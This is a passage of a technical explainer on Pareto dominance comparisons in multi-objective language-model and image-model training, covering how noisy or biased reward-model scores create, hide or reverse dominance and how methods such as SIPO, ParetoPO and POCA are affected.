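# Pareto dominance comparisons with noisy learned reward scores

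## Dominance, reward models and two kinds of score error

Pareto dominance is a way to compare candidates on several criteria without deciding how much each criterion matters. One candidate Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. The idea is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and engineers have long used it to search for designs that trade off criteria such as cost and weight. People who train AI language models also use it, because they want responses to be good in several respects, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

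The comparison needs a score for each candidate on each criterion. Human judges are too slow and expensive to supply millions of scores, so training pipelines often use reward models, which are models trained to score candidates as a stand-in for human judgement. Their scores contain errors. These errors can make the comparison wrong, even though dominance seems like a cautious test because it requires every criterion to favour the same candidate, or at least not to favour the other one.

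### Dominance, the front and sorting

In this invented example, four responses to the same prompt have the following true scores, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second: A (0.8, 0.6), B (0.5, 0.5), C (0.3, 0.9) and D (0.2, 0.2). A true score is the score a response would get from the judgement that the reward model stands in for.

A beats B on both criteria, so A dominates B. A, B and C each dominate D. A and C are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other, because A is more helpful and C is more harmless. B and C are incomparable for the same reason, even though B looks mediocre.

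The non-dominated front is the set of candidates that no other candidate in the group dominates, here A and C. Membership depends on which other candidates are in the group, so removing A would put B on the front even though B is no better than before.

Non-dominated sorting turns this into a ranking of the whole group. It gives the members of the front rank 1, sets them aside, gives the front of the remaining candidates rank 2, and continues until no candidates are left. In the example, A and C get rank 1, B gets rank 2 and D gets rank 3. The standard account comes from Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, which introduced the widely used search method NSGA-II. To avoid repeating comparisons, Deb and colleagues store how many others dominate each candidate and which ones it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front.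 Removing them lowers the counts of the candidates they dominated, and those whose counts drop to zero form the next front.

Definitions of dominance vary between authors, mostly in how they treat ties. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a method for comparing language models from human votes. It uses a stricter rule, under which one model dominates another only if it is better on every objective. A candidate scoring (0.8, 0.5) would then not be dominated by A, because the two tie on helpfulness, while under the usual definition it would be. Shan, Ai and Ren argue that a user who cares only about the tied objective has no performance reason to discard either model. Ties are common when a criterion is a count and rare when it is a decimal from a neural network, so the two rules usually give the same answer for learned scores.

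Another result from Shan and colleagues matters more for learned scores. They prove that the front stays the same when each model's underlying score on an objective is replaced with its average probability of beating the other models. The replacement keeps the models in the same order, and dominance depends only on the order of the candidates on each criterion. Stretching or shifting a criterion's scale therefore doesn't affect dominance, provided that the same order-preserving change applies to every candidate.

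### How a reward model learns its scores

A typical reward model is a language model with a different final layer. It takes the prompt and the response together as input, and a final linear layer converts its internal representation of the last token into one number, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes. The training data usually contain no target scores, only people's choices of the better of two responses to a prompt.

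The Bradley-Terry model connects the choices to the numbers. For a prompt x and responses a and b with scores r(x, a) and r(x, b), it sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. If the preferred response already scores well above the other, the pair changes the model little. If it scores lower, training pushes its score up and the other's down.

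The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The training data therefore fit both versions equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state this formally in *Helping or Herding?*. For any reward model r(x, y), there is an equally good one r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. A single score therefore means little by itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as the probability that a response is correct.

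The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect dominance between responses to the same prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. When responses answer different prompts, the gap between their scores may come entirely from the difference between the two prompts' constants. Policies (trained models) can be compared by their average scores if they answer the same prompts, since the same constants enter both averages, but not if each policy has its own set of prompts.

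Common normalisation only partly solves this problem. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes shifting a reward model's output so that the reference answers in its dataset have an average score of zero. This sets one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues address the problem during training by adding a small term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They also point out that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", do not have these undetermined constants.

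Another limitation of choices between two responses is that they record which response won but not by how much, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank*. The reward model has to infer the strength of a preference by generalising from many pairs. This would not matter for dominance if the scores had no errors, because dominance depends only on their order. When the scores do have errors, the size of a lead matters a great deal, because errors can more easily reverse a small lead.

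### Counted criteria and learned criteria

Some criteria can be scored without a reward model. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) train language models that call outside tools such as search engines. For each question, the model produces a group of trajectories, which are complete runs of text and tool calls. Non-dominated sorting then ranks the trajectories on task success and economical tool use.

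The economy score is exp(−α|N − N*|), where N is the number of tool calls in the trajectory, N* is the lowest number in any successful trajectory so far, and α sets how steep the penalty is. N* is an estimate that can fall later in training if the model finds a shorter route, but it is the same for every trajectory in the group. No successful trajectory has an N below N*, so among successful trajectories, fewer calls always mean a higher score. Their ranking therefore depends only on the number of tool calls, which a program can count without error.

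Whether users want fewer tool calls is a question about the choice of criterion. Once that criterion is chosen, the count measures it exactly. If one successful trajectory made three calls and another made five, no further evidence will reverse their order. With learned helpfulness scores, further evidence could show that a trajectory scored 0.6 is more helpful than one scored 0.7. The sorting procedure treats both kinds of number identically, which is convenient but also a little dangerous, because a method that works well on counts can take learned scores without any change to its code.

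### Wrong functions and noisy functions

Engineers met a version of this problem well before language models. In *Multi-objective optimisation in the presence of uncertainty*, Fieldsend and Everson (2005) credit Evan Hughes with the distinction that matters most here, between scoring functions that are wrong but repeatable and those that are noisy. Hughes drew it in 2001 while working out how to rank candidates under uncertainty and noise. A wrong but repeatable function misrepresents the real system but gives the same candidate the same score every time, while a noisy function's score for the same candidate varies between evaluations.

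For reward models it helps to write the two together:

learned score = true score + fixed error + repeat noise.

The score error is the difference between the observed score and the true score. It consists of repeat noise and a fixed error. Repeat noise changes each time the same candidate is scored, and averaging reduces it. If one evaluation has noise with standard deviation s, the mean of n independent evaluations has noise with standard deviation s/√n. The fixed error is the same in every evaluation, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

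Most published remedies for noise address error that averages out to zero. Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025), in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems*, model each observation as a mean plus this kind of error, and they look for the front of the means. They warn that an overestimated candidate can stay in the front permanently unless the search evaluates it again. Their advice is sound when the mean is the quantity one wants, but a reward model's mean is the true score plus the fixed error, so repeated scoring gives a more precise estimate of the wrong front. Fieldsend and Everson, who also work on the noisy case, say their methods could work for a wrong but repeatable function if information about its inaccuracies is available. That information has to come from a source other than repeated scoring, such as fresh human judgements.

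An ordinary reward model's errors are almost entirely of the wrong-but-repeatable kind, because it makes one pass through the network and draws no random numbers. Its scores can still vary slightly, since computers round when they add and the order of addition affects the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on which other requests share the batch. In a model that writes text, such a small difference can change the choice between two nearly tied words and then the rest of the answer, but in a reward model it changes only the last digits of the score. For a sense of scale, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that moving the padding (the filler that makes sequences equally long) from one side to the other changed the average score of a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by about 0.0005.

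Some reward models, however, give varying scores by design. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) presents one for images that adds freshly sampled noise to its input at every evaluation. Scoring the same candidates several times is an easy and worthwhile way to check whether a model's scores vary. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a pipeline for training AI agents, includes such a check, with a consistency measure that falls as the variance between repeated scores rises. A deterministic reward model gets the maximum on this measure however bad its scores are, so it is sensible that the pipeline also requires a minimum on each of its other measures.

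Language-model judges have both random and fixed errors. These judges are general-purpose models that a developer prompts to grade or compare responses, and they usually produce their verdicts by sampling, which introduces chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two older OpenAI models the same comparisons 50 times each, over 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and on one question 56% did. The response pairs were deliberately close in quality, which made the test hard, and their order varied between trials, which may account for some of the disagreement. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. One of the judges also favoured whichever response came first in 21 of the 29 tasks. This is a fixed error, so repeating the comparison in the same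 order would not remove it. Yagubyan found that 11 repeats were enough, on average, for a majority vote to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, but that verdict may itself be wrong.

A larger study makes it possible to compare the sizes of the two. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language-model judges score 977 Portuguese school essays three times each, and divided up the variance in the scores:

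| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% |
| Overall severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| Disagreement between judges about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeat noise | 7.8% |

Differences between essay topics make up most of the rest. Severity mostly cancels in a dominance comparison, as C(x) does, because a harsh judge who scores both candidates lowers both scores by the same amount. It does not cancel completely if it changes with the quality of the essay, as Sunkavalli found on some of the essay sets. Disagreement about particular essays does not cancel, and it was nearly twice as large as the repeat noise. This disagreement understates the fixed error, because a mistake that all 12 judges share would appear in the table as a difference between essays.

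Nine of the 12 judges passed the study's consistency threshold with a single scoring. But their correlations with the human scores were only around 0.5, partly because of errors in the human scores. More repeats would have made the judges' scores more consistent but not more accurate.

### The four candidates with learned scores

Suppose two reward models score the four candidates from the earlier example. These scores are also invented, and each pair gives helpfulness first, then harmlessness.

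| Candidate | True scores | Learned scores | Score errors | True rank | Learned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 | −0.2, −0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6 | +0.2, +0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.8 | +0.1, −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.1, 0.1 | +0.9, −0.1 | 3 | 1 |

The front was A and C. It is now B, C and D.

A truly dominates B, leading by 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness. In the learned scores, A trails by 0.1 on both, so B appears to dominate A. None of the four score errors is larger than 0.2, but they add because A's scores are too low and B's are too high. The difference error (the error in the score difference between two candidates on one criterion) is therefore 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The reversal produces both a false dominance, B over A, and a missed dominance, A over B.

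The mistaken comparison with B also removes A, the candidate with the highest true helpfulness in the group, from the front. Neither C nor D dominates A, even in the learned scores, so A would otherwise have stayed there.

D enters the front for a different reason. It is actually the worst of the four on both criteria, and the harmlessness model correctly ranks it last. But a candidate must at least match D's helpfulness score of 1.1 to dominate it, and no other candidate does. The sole highest score on any one criterion guarantees a place in the front, so D would still have rank 1, level with C, even if its harmlessness score were −50. The error on D's helpfulness score was +0.9. An error of up to +0.5 would have left the score at 0.7 or below, and B would still have dominated D.

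Shifting the scales does not help. If a different per-prompt constant lowered all four helpfulness scores by 5, the front would still be B, C and D. Rescoring does not help either, because a deterministic reward model will return 1.1 for D every time.

With a sampled judge, averaging repeated runs can even make the front more likely to be wrong. Suppose the judge's helpfulness scores centre on the same learned values, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.3, and its harmlessness scores do not vary. In about one run in six, B outscores D on helpfulness, and D correctly drops out of the front. With the average of nine runs, this happens only about once in 400.

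## Choosing what the dominance comparison decides in training

Some training pipelines turn each case of dominance into a preference pair. Others rank a whole group of candidates and convert the ranks into training signals, or keep the best and worst candidates and ignore the rest. This choice determines how much of the training signal a wrong comparison affects.

### Building preference pairs

Training data with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness often contain conflicts, where annotators judged one response in a pair more helpful and the other more harmless. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports conflicts in 54% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions.

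Conflicting preference labels are a problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, so when the two labels on a pair disagree, they push the model in opposite directions. When 90% of the training pairs had conflicting labels, one DPO-based method produced a model little better than the one it started from.

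The proposed remedy, SIPO, is to find a third response that beats both members of a conflicting pair on both criteria:

1. Train one copy of the model for each criterion with DPO.
2. For each conflicting pair, generate new responses to the same prompt by mixing the copies' word predictions in different proportions.
3. Have the model write suggestions for improving each new response, then rewrite the response to follow them.
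4. Score the new responses and the two originals. Keep a new response only if it beats both originals on every score, and if several pass, take the one with the highest average.
5. Make two preference pairs, with the selected response preferred to each original, and train the copies further on them.

The scores in step 4 are learned, and they come from the DPO-trained copies themselves. A model trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model, because training raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The usual implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is

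β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

plus a constant for each prompt that cancels in comparisons. Here π is the trained model's probability for the response, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a scale factor. SIPO's published formula leaves out π_ref. If its code does the same, longer responses start at a disadvantage, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole.

The six scoring models are the two copies and four blends of their weights. This test is stricter than ordinary dominance because it allows no ties, but the blends can inherit the copies' mistakes. SIPO found a suitable response for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting pairs in BeaverTails and 369 of 582 in HelpSteer, a dataset where the criteria were correctness and verbosity. The pass rate may be high partly because the same copies also generated the new responses, and language models tend to assign high probability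 to their own text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also scored the selected responses with separately released reward models. On HelpSteer, the selected responses scored higher on average than the originals on both criteria. On BeaverTails, they were much more harmless, but their average helpfulness was 0.4 points below that of the originals that annotators had labelled more helpful, even though every selected response had supposedly beaten those originals on helpfulness. So by the external model's scores, at least some of the dominance was false, but we can't tell how much from an average. The external models also make errors, and the study did not test score error further.

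The filter was still useful. SIPO's final models scored on average 2.1 points higher on helpfulness and 3.0 points higher on harmlessness than competing methods, again according to the external reward models. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter with a random selection of the same size, performance fell more than when they removed the rewriting step.

Building preference pairs avoids most of these doubts when a program can compute the scores. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools, with rewards for matching the correct tool calls, for the length of the reasoning and, in some runs, for format. An existing method discards any response that is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. Xu and colleagues found that, with two rewards, 88% of the discarded responses still dominated or were dominated by another response in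 their group, so they turned those relations into preference pairs. On a test of 597 questions, this raised a small model's accuracy from 62.5% to 65.0%. The evidence is modest, since the gain is about 15 questions in a single run. Choosing the pairs by a summed reward instead of by dominance gave 61.8%. Requiring strict improvement on both rewards gave 63.5%, because it discarded pairs tied on one reward. Such ties are rare with learned scores.

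Training can also use all the dominance relations in a group at once. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) train the model to raise the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with those relations. Incomparable responses can appear in either order. Their criteria are pass-or-fail checks, such as the individual tests for a computer program.

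One experiment shows why someone might prefer dominance to an average. The task was to write a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Training on the fraction of checks passed produced programs that passed 98% of the checks on average but handled 33 correctly only 0.03% of the time. Training with dominance produced programs that handled 33 correctly 99.3% of the time.

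The joint method also beat ordinary DPO trained on the same dominance pairs, by 44.7% to 39.7%, on a test of short Python problems, but the two scored almost the same on an instruction-following test. Neither method can learn from a group in which no response dominates another. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checks may contain errors, but they do not test their effect.

### Turning ranks into training signals

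Reinforcement learning usually needs a number for every candidate, including the incomparable ones. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability. The advantage is normally the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With several criteria, the reward is often a weighted sum of their scores.

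ParetoPO, the method that Li, Qian and colleagues developed for tool-using models, bases the advantage on rank instead. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Sample eight trajectories and score them on task success and economical tool use.
2. Rank them by non-dominated sorting.
3. Give each trajectory of rank ρ a base advantage of N_rank − ρ + 1, where N_rank is the number of ranks. With three ranks, the base advantages are 3, 2 and 1.
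4. Calculate a weighted sum of each trajectory's two scores, and rescale the sums within each rank so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If they are all equal, use 0.5.
5. Add β × (rescaled sum − 0.5) to the base advantage.

The adjustment in step 5 is at most β/2 in either direction, and neighbouring ranks are 1 apart. The lowest advantage in one rank is therefore at least 1 − β above the highest advantage in the next worse rank. Since β is no greater than 1, a trajectory can never have a higher advantage than one from a better rank. The experiments used β = 0.5, which leaves a gap of at least 0.5.

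This guarantee has an odd consequence even when every score is exact. The example below uses ParetoPO's published settings, with weights of 0.6 for success and 0.4 for economy. It assumes the model solved the question with a single tool call earlier in training, so one call earns the full economy score.

| Trajectory | Success, economy | Weighted sum | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls | 1, 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 2.25 |
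| Wrong, 1 call | 0, 1.00 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Correct, 4 calls | 1, 0.12 | 0.65 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, 3 calls | 0, 0.25 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.75 |

A wrong answer with one tool call gets a higher advantage than a correct answer with four. The weighted sum favours the correct answer, but the guarantee prevents the weights from changing the rank order. Under dominance, task success can never make up for extra tool calls, so this ranking may be a poor choice where that trade would be acceptable.

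On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO answered 80.0% correctly with an average of 0.9 tool calls. Training for accuracy alone gave 77.8% with 2.1 calls, and replacing ParetoPO's rank-based advantages with ordinary GRPO advantages gave 77.0% with 1.0. Changing the weights to 0.2 for success and 0.8 for economy reduced accuracy to 71.5%.

Li, Qian and colleagues did not test the effect of score errors, and their criteria produce few such errors. The accuracy score checks for an exact match with the reference answer, which can fail if a correct answer has an unexpected form, and the economy score depends on a count. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the ranking would perform with learned helpfulness scores.

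ParetoPO does deal with one kind of instability, in an earlier stage of training that uses a weighted sum. This stage measures progress by hypervolume, which for two criteria is the area that a front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. A checkpoint (a saved version of the model) adds to the area if its validation results extend the front. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, had proposed multiplying the rewards by

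0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV is the area that the latest checkpoint added. The factor is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing, and approaches 2 for very large gains.

Li, Qian and colleagues were concerned that a lucky checkpoint or a series of tool failures would make this factor unstable. They replaced ΔHV with a running average:

smoothed gain now = γ × previous smoothed gain + (1 − γ) × ΔHV now,

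with γ set to 0.5. Suppose one checkpoint adds an area of 0.2 and the checkpoints before and after it add nothing. The original factor jumps from 0.50 to 0.80 and straight back. The smoothed factor rises to 0.65 and then falls to 0.57 and 0.54.

Smoothing spreads out a lucky gain but does not correct it. The lucky result enters the stored front at its full value, and later checkpoints make progress only if they extend the front beyond it. It is also unclear how the signal affects training at all, because the factor is the same for every trajectory in a training step and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. Unless the implementation omits that division, changes in hypervolume do not affect the advantages.

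ParetoPO's convergence proof adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the trajectories' returns because ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which makes them hard to handle with calculus. The added noise turns each yes-or-no dominance relation into a smoothly varying probability, and the proof then lets the noise shrink towards zero. The training algorithm never adds this noise, and the size of the noise is not based on any measurement of reward error, so the proof does not guarantee any protection against wrong scores.

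### Keeping only the best and worst fronts

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *POCA*, use dominance to decide which candidates should influence training at all. They train image generators to put legible text in pictures, such as the title on a film poster. For each prompt, their method does the following:

1. Generate 16 images and score each one on three criteria.
2. Find the non-dominated front. This is the best front.
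3. Reverse the sign of every score and find the front again. This gives the worst front, which contains the images that do not dominate any other image.
4. Set the advantage of every image outside these two fronts to zero, and update the model using the rest.

Fan and colleagues describe the best front as a source of positive signals and the worst as a source of negative ones. Their formulas do not guarantee this, because each remaining image's advantage comes from its rewards, not its front. The two fronts can also overlap, since an image that is incomparable with all the others belongs to both. With three criteria, the fronts tend to be large. If the three scores were unrelated, each front would contain about 6.5 of the 16 images on average.

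POCA is much more exposed to score error than ParetoPO because learned models contribute to all three of its scores. For text accuracy, a character-recognition model reads the words in the image, and a program counts the edits needed to turn them into the requested text. The count is exact, but the model may misread the image. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, scores how well the image fits the prompt. HPS-v2.1, which learned from human ratings, scores its visual appeal. If one image alone has the highest aesthetic score, it stays on the best front even if that score is a mistake, as D did in the earlier example.

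On an English benchmark, POCA rendered 76.5% of the text correctly, compared with 72.5% for GRPO with an equally weighted sum. But POCA also gives the model easier prompts first. Without this curriculum, selection by fronts reached 73.8%, so the selection accounts for only about a third of the improvement. Using both fronts gave higher text accuracy than using only the best front (72.3%) or only the worst front (72.7%).

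The learned aesthetic score was slightly worse with POCA (0.2694) than with ordinary GRPO (0.2708). But the 22 people who judged 50 sets of images preferred POCA's for aesthetics, text accuracy and fit to the prompt. A difference this small in the learned score may mean little to human viewers. The human judgements support the finished model, but the participants did not judge individual dominance decisions, and Fan and colleagues did not test how often score errors put an image in the wrong front.

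*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) combines front selection with pair-building. It uses several reward models to find the best and worst fronts, then makes a preference pair from one image sampled from each. The image from the best front may not dominate the one from the worst, so even perfect scores can produce a pair with conflicting preferences. SIPO was designed to avoid such pairs.

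### What one wrong comparison costs

The four candidates from the earlier example can show how the consequences differ. Suppose B's learned scores are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness when both should be 0.5, and all the other learned scores are correct. B again appears to dominate A, but this time all the other comparisons are correct.

If the pipeline builds preference pairs, a wrong comparison of A and B mislabels one pair, which trains the model to prefer B to A. The pairs in which A, B and C each beat D are still correct. A single mistake can do somewhat more damage in SIPO, because each selected response appears in two pairs. But a developer who doubts a comparison can leave that pair out and lose only one training example.

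Ranking does not offer this option, because every candidate needs a rank. Under ParetoPO's rule, A's base advantage falls from 3 to 2 and B's rises from 2 to 3. The error can also affect candidates whose own scores are correct. If we add a fifth candidate, E, with true scores of 0.75 and 0.3, A dominates E, while B and E are truly incomparable. With correct scores, C has a base advantage of 3 and E has 2. With B's inflated scores, B appears to dominate A, which dominates E, which dominates D, so there are four ranks instead of three. C's base advantage rises to 4 while E's stays at 2, so C's lead over E doubles even though neither candidate's scores have changed.

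If the pipeline keeps only the best and worst fronts, a scoring error can exclude a good candidate from training. With the original four candidates and correct scores, A and C form the best front, D forms the worst, and B gets an advantage of zero. B's inflated scores put it on the best front and push A off. A still dominates D, so A is not on the worst front either. A therefore gets an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the most helpful response in the group.

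## How score errors create, hide and reverse dominance

The error rate of dominance comparisons depends on the number of criteria and on how large the score errors are relative to the true differences between candidates. Simple models give useful estimates of this rate for pairs and groups of candidates.

### Two candidates

Suppose a pipeline compares responses a and b to the same prompt on K criteria. On criterion k, the difference between their learned scores is

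d_k = δ_k + e_k,

where δ_k is the true difference and e_k is the difference error. Assume that the difference errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that they are independent across criteria. (Correlated errors change the results, as the next section explains.) If each score has its own independent error with standard deviation s, then τ = s√2, or about 1.4s.

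The probabilities below describe many different pairs with the same true differences but different errors, not repeated scoring of one pair.

Response a gets the higher learned score on criterion k with probability Φ(δ_k/τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since the errors are independent, a appears to dominate b with probability

Φ(δ_1/τ) × Φ(δ_2/τ) × … × Φ(δ_K/τ).

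Fieldsend and Everson use the same kind of product to estimate, from noisy scores, the probability that one candidate truly dominates another.

If the two responses are equally good on every criterion, every factor is 1/2. Each response then appears to dominate the other with probability (1/2)^K, so the probability of false dominance in one direction or the other is 2^(1−K), which is one half with two criteria. This probability does not depend on τ, so a more accurate reward model does not lower it, because even a small error breaks an exact tie.

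Suppose a is truly better than b by τ on every criterion. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so a appears to dominate b with probability 0.84^K, and b appears to dominate a with probability 0.16^K.

| Criteria | False dominance between equal candidates | True dominance appears (lead of τ on every criterion) | Dominance appears reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 60% | 0.4% |
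| 5 | 6% | 42% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | under 0.001% |

Adding criteria reduces false dominance because errors have to favour the same candidate on every criterion to create it. It also increases missed dominance, since a single large error in the wrong direction is enough to hide real dominance.

Comparing summed scores would avoid most of these misses. With ten criteria, a's true lead in the sum is 10τ, and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of about 3.2τ. Candidate a therefore has the higher sum in 99.9% of pairs but appears dominant in only 18%. However, a candidate can also have the higher sum while being worse on some criteria.

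When the leads differ in size, the smallest one matters most. In the earlier example with four candidates, A truly leads B by 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness. If τ is 0.2 on both criteria, A gets the higher helpfulness score 93% of the time and the higher harmlessness score 69% of the time. A appears to dominate B in 65% of such pairs, B appears to dominate A in 2%, and they look incomparable in 33%. A perfect helpfulness model would raise the rate at which A appears to dominate B from 65% to only 69%, while halving τ for harmlessness would raise it to 79%.

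True ties are especially hard to preserve in learned scores. A candidate that is far better on nine criteria and exactly equal on the tenth dominates under the usual definition. But its learned score on the tenth criterion is lower half of the time, so its dominance appears in at most half of such pairs. Each further criterion with a true tie halves the probability of detecting dominance again, so adding a criterion that rarely separates the candidates can hide true dominance.

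False dominance does limited harm when the candidates are equally good, but it is more serious when they offer a real trade-off. Suppose a is better by τ on helpfulness and b is better by τ on harmlessness. One of them appears to dominate if score errors reverse exactly one of these differences, which happens in 27% of such pairs, or 4% if the true differences are 2τ.

### Groups of candidates

Most of the training methods described earlier compare a whole group of candidates. Suppose that N candidates are equally good on two criteria, so that their learned scores differ only because of independent errors. List them from the highest to the lowest score on the first criterion. Only candidates earlier in the list can dominate the i-th candidate, so it is on the front exactly when its second score is the highest among the first i. Each of those i candidates is equally likely to have the highest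 second score, so the probability is 1/i. The expected size of the front is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

which is called the harmonic number. For 16 candidates it is about 3.4, and the standard deviation of the front size is about 1.3.

The same sorting trick works with more criteria. Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, describe how it reduces a problem with K criteria to one with K − 1. The i-th candidate in the list is on the front if none of the earlier ones dominates it on the remaining criteria. Writing F_K(N) for the expected front size gives

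F_K(N) = F_{K−1}(1)/1 + F_{K−1}(2)/2 + … + F_{K−1}(N)/N.

For 16 equally good candidates, the expected front has 6.5 members with three criteria, 9.5 with four, 11.9 with five and 15.8 with ten.

Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, for large groups of N candidates, dominance almost disappears at around 2 log₂ N criteria. A rough count explains the threshold. There are about N² ordered pairs of candidates, and with K criteria the first dominates the second with probability 2^(−K), so the expected number of dominance relations falls to about one when 2^K = N². For 16 candidates, the threshold is eight criteria, where the recurrence above gives an average of only 0.8 candidates outside the front.

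Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, note that the probability of being on the front is the same for every continuous distribution, as long as the scores are independent, so these figures don't require normal errors. Coarse grades behave differently because they produce ties. If a judge assigned "pass" or "fail" on each criterion by coin flip, their formula for this case gives an average front of 4.1 out of 16 candidates with two criteria and 2.8 with three. Most of the candidates on these fronts passed every criterion.

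Pure noise can therefore produce a front that looks reasonable. Perfectly accurate scores would give the same average front size if the candidates' true qualities were unrelated across criteria, because the derivation assumes only that the orderings are random. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) drew random groups of ten candidates from artificial test problems with exact scores and nearly unrelated criteria. About 30% of the candidates were on the front with two criteria and about 50% with three, close to the 29% and 51% that pure noise would give.

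Trade-offs between criteria make fronts larger. Hwang and Tsai model this by spreading candidates evenly over a region where the scores cannot add up to more than 1. With two criteria, their formula gives a front of about 6.1 candidates out of 16, compared with 3.4 for unrelated scores. A large front may therefore reflect a real trade-off, but errors that tend to push the two scores in opposite directions would also enlarge the front.

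Larger groups also give errors more chances to push a good candidate off the front. In an example with 16 candidates, one is truly better by τ on both criteria than the other 15, which are equally good, and every score has an independent error. The true front contains only the best candidate. In the learned scores, that candidate is alone on the front in about 15% of groups and off the front in about 20%. With a single rival, it would be off the front only 2.5% of the time.

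### Evolutionary search with noisy scores

Evolutionary algorithms use dominance repeatedly. They keep a population of candidates, create new ones by randomly changing (mutation) or combining (crossover) existing ones, and use the scores to decide which to keep. Errors can therefore accumulate over many rounds. Fieldsend and Everson point out that noise can make the search reject good candidates, and that lucky errors can make the final front look better than anything achievable. But theorists have proved that some algorithms find the complete true front even with a fair amount of noise.

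*Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (Dinot, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple problem called OneMinMax. The candidates are strings of n bits, and the two criteria are the number of ones and the number of zeros. Every string is on the true front, so the task is to collect n + 1 strings, one for each possible number of ones. The algorithm, SEMO, picks a string from its population, flips one random bit and scores the result. The new string replaces any existing string with the same score.

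The noise acts before scoring. With probability p, the evaluation flips one random bit, so the string gets the score of a slightly different string. Dinot and colleagues compare two ways of handling this:

- **SEMO keeps each string's first score.** It covers the front in an expected time of order n² log n, the same as without noise, if p is at most α/n for a suitable constant α.
- **SEMO rescores every string in each round.** The same guarantee requires p to be at most β/n² for a suitable constant β. If p is much larger than log(n)/n², the expected time grows faster than any polynomial in n.

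Rescoring does worse because it creates more chances for error. When the front is nearly complete, each round rescores about n strings, so about np of them get a wrong score. A wrong score can make two different strings look the same, and SEMO then deletes one of them. Each round has only about a 1/n chance of recreating a particular missing string, so SEMO loses strings faster than it recreates them unless p is around 1/n² or smaller.

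In *Analysing the Robustness of NSGA-II under Noise*, Dang, Opris and colleagues (2023) consider much larger errors. With probability p, an evaluation adds the same bonus to a candidate's score on every criterion. The bonus exceeds the range of true scores, so any candidate that gets it dominates every candidate that does not. The algorithm redraws the noise in each generation.

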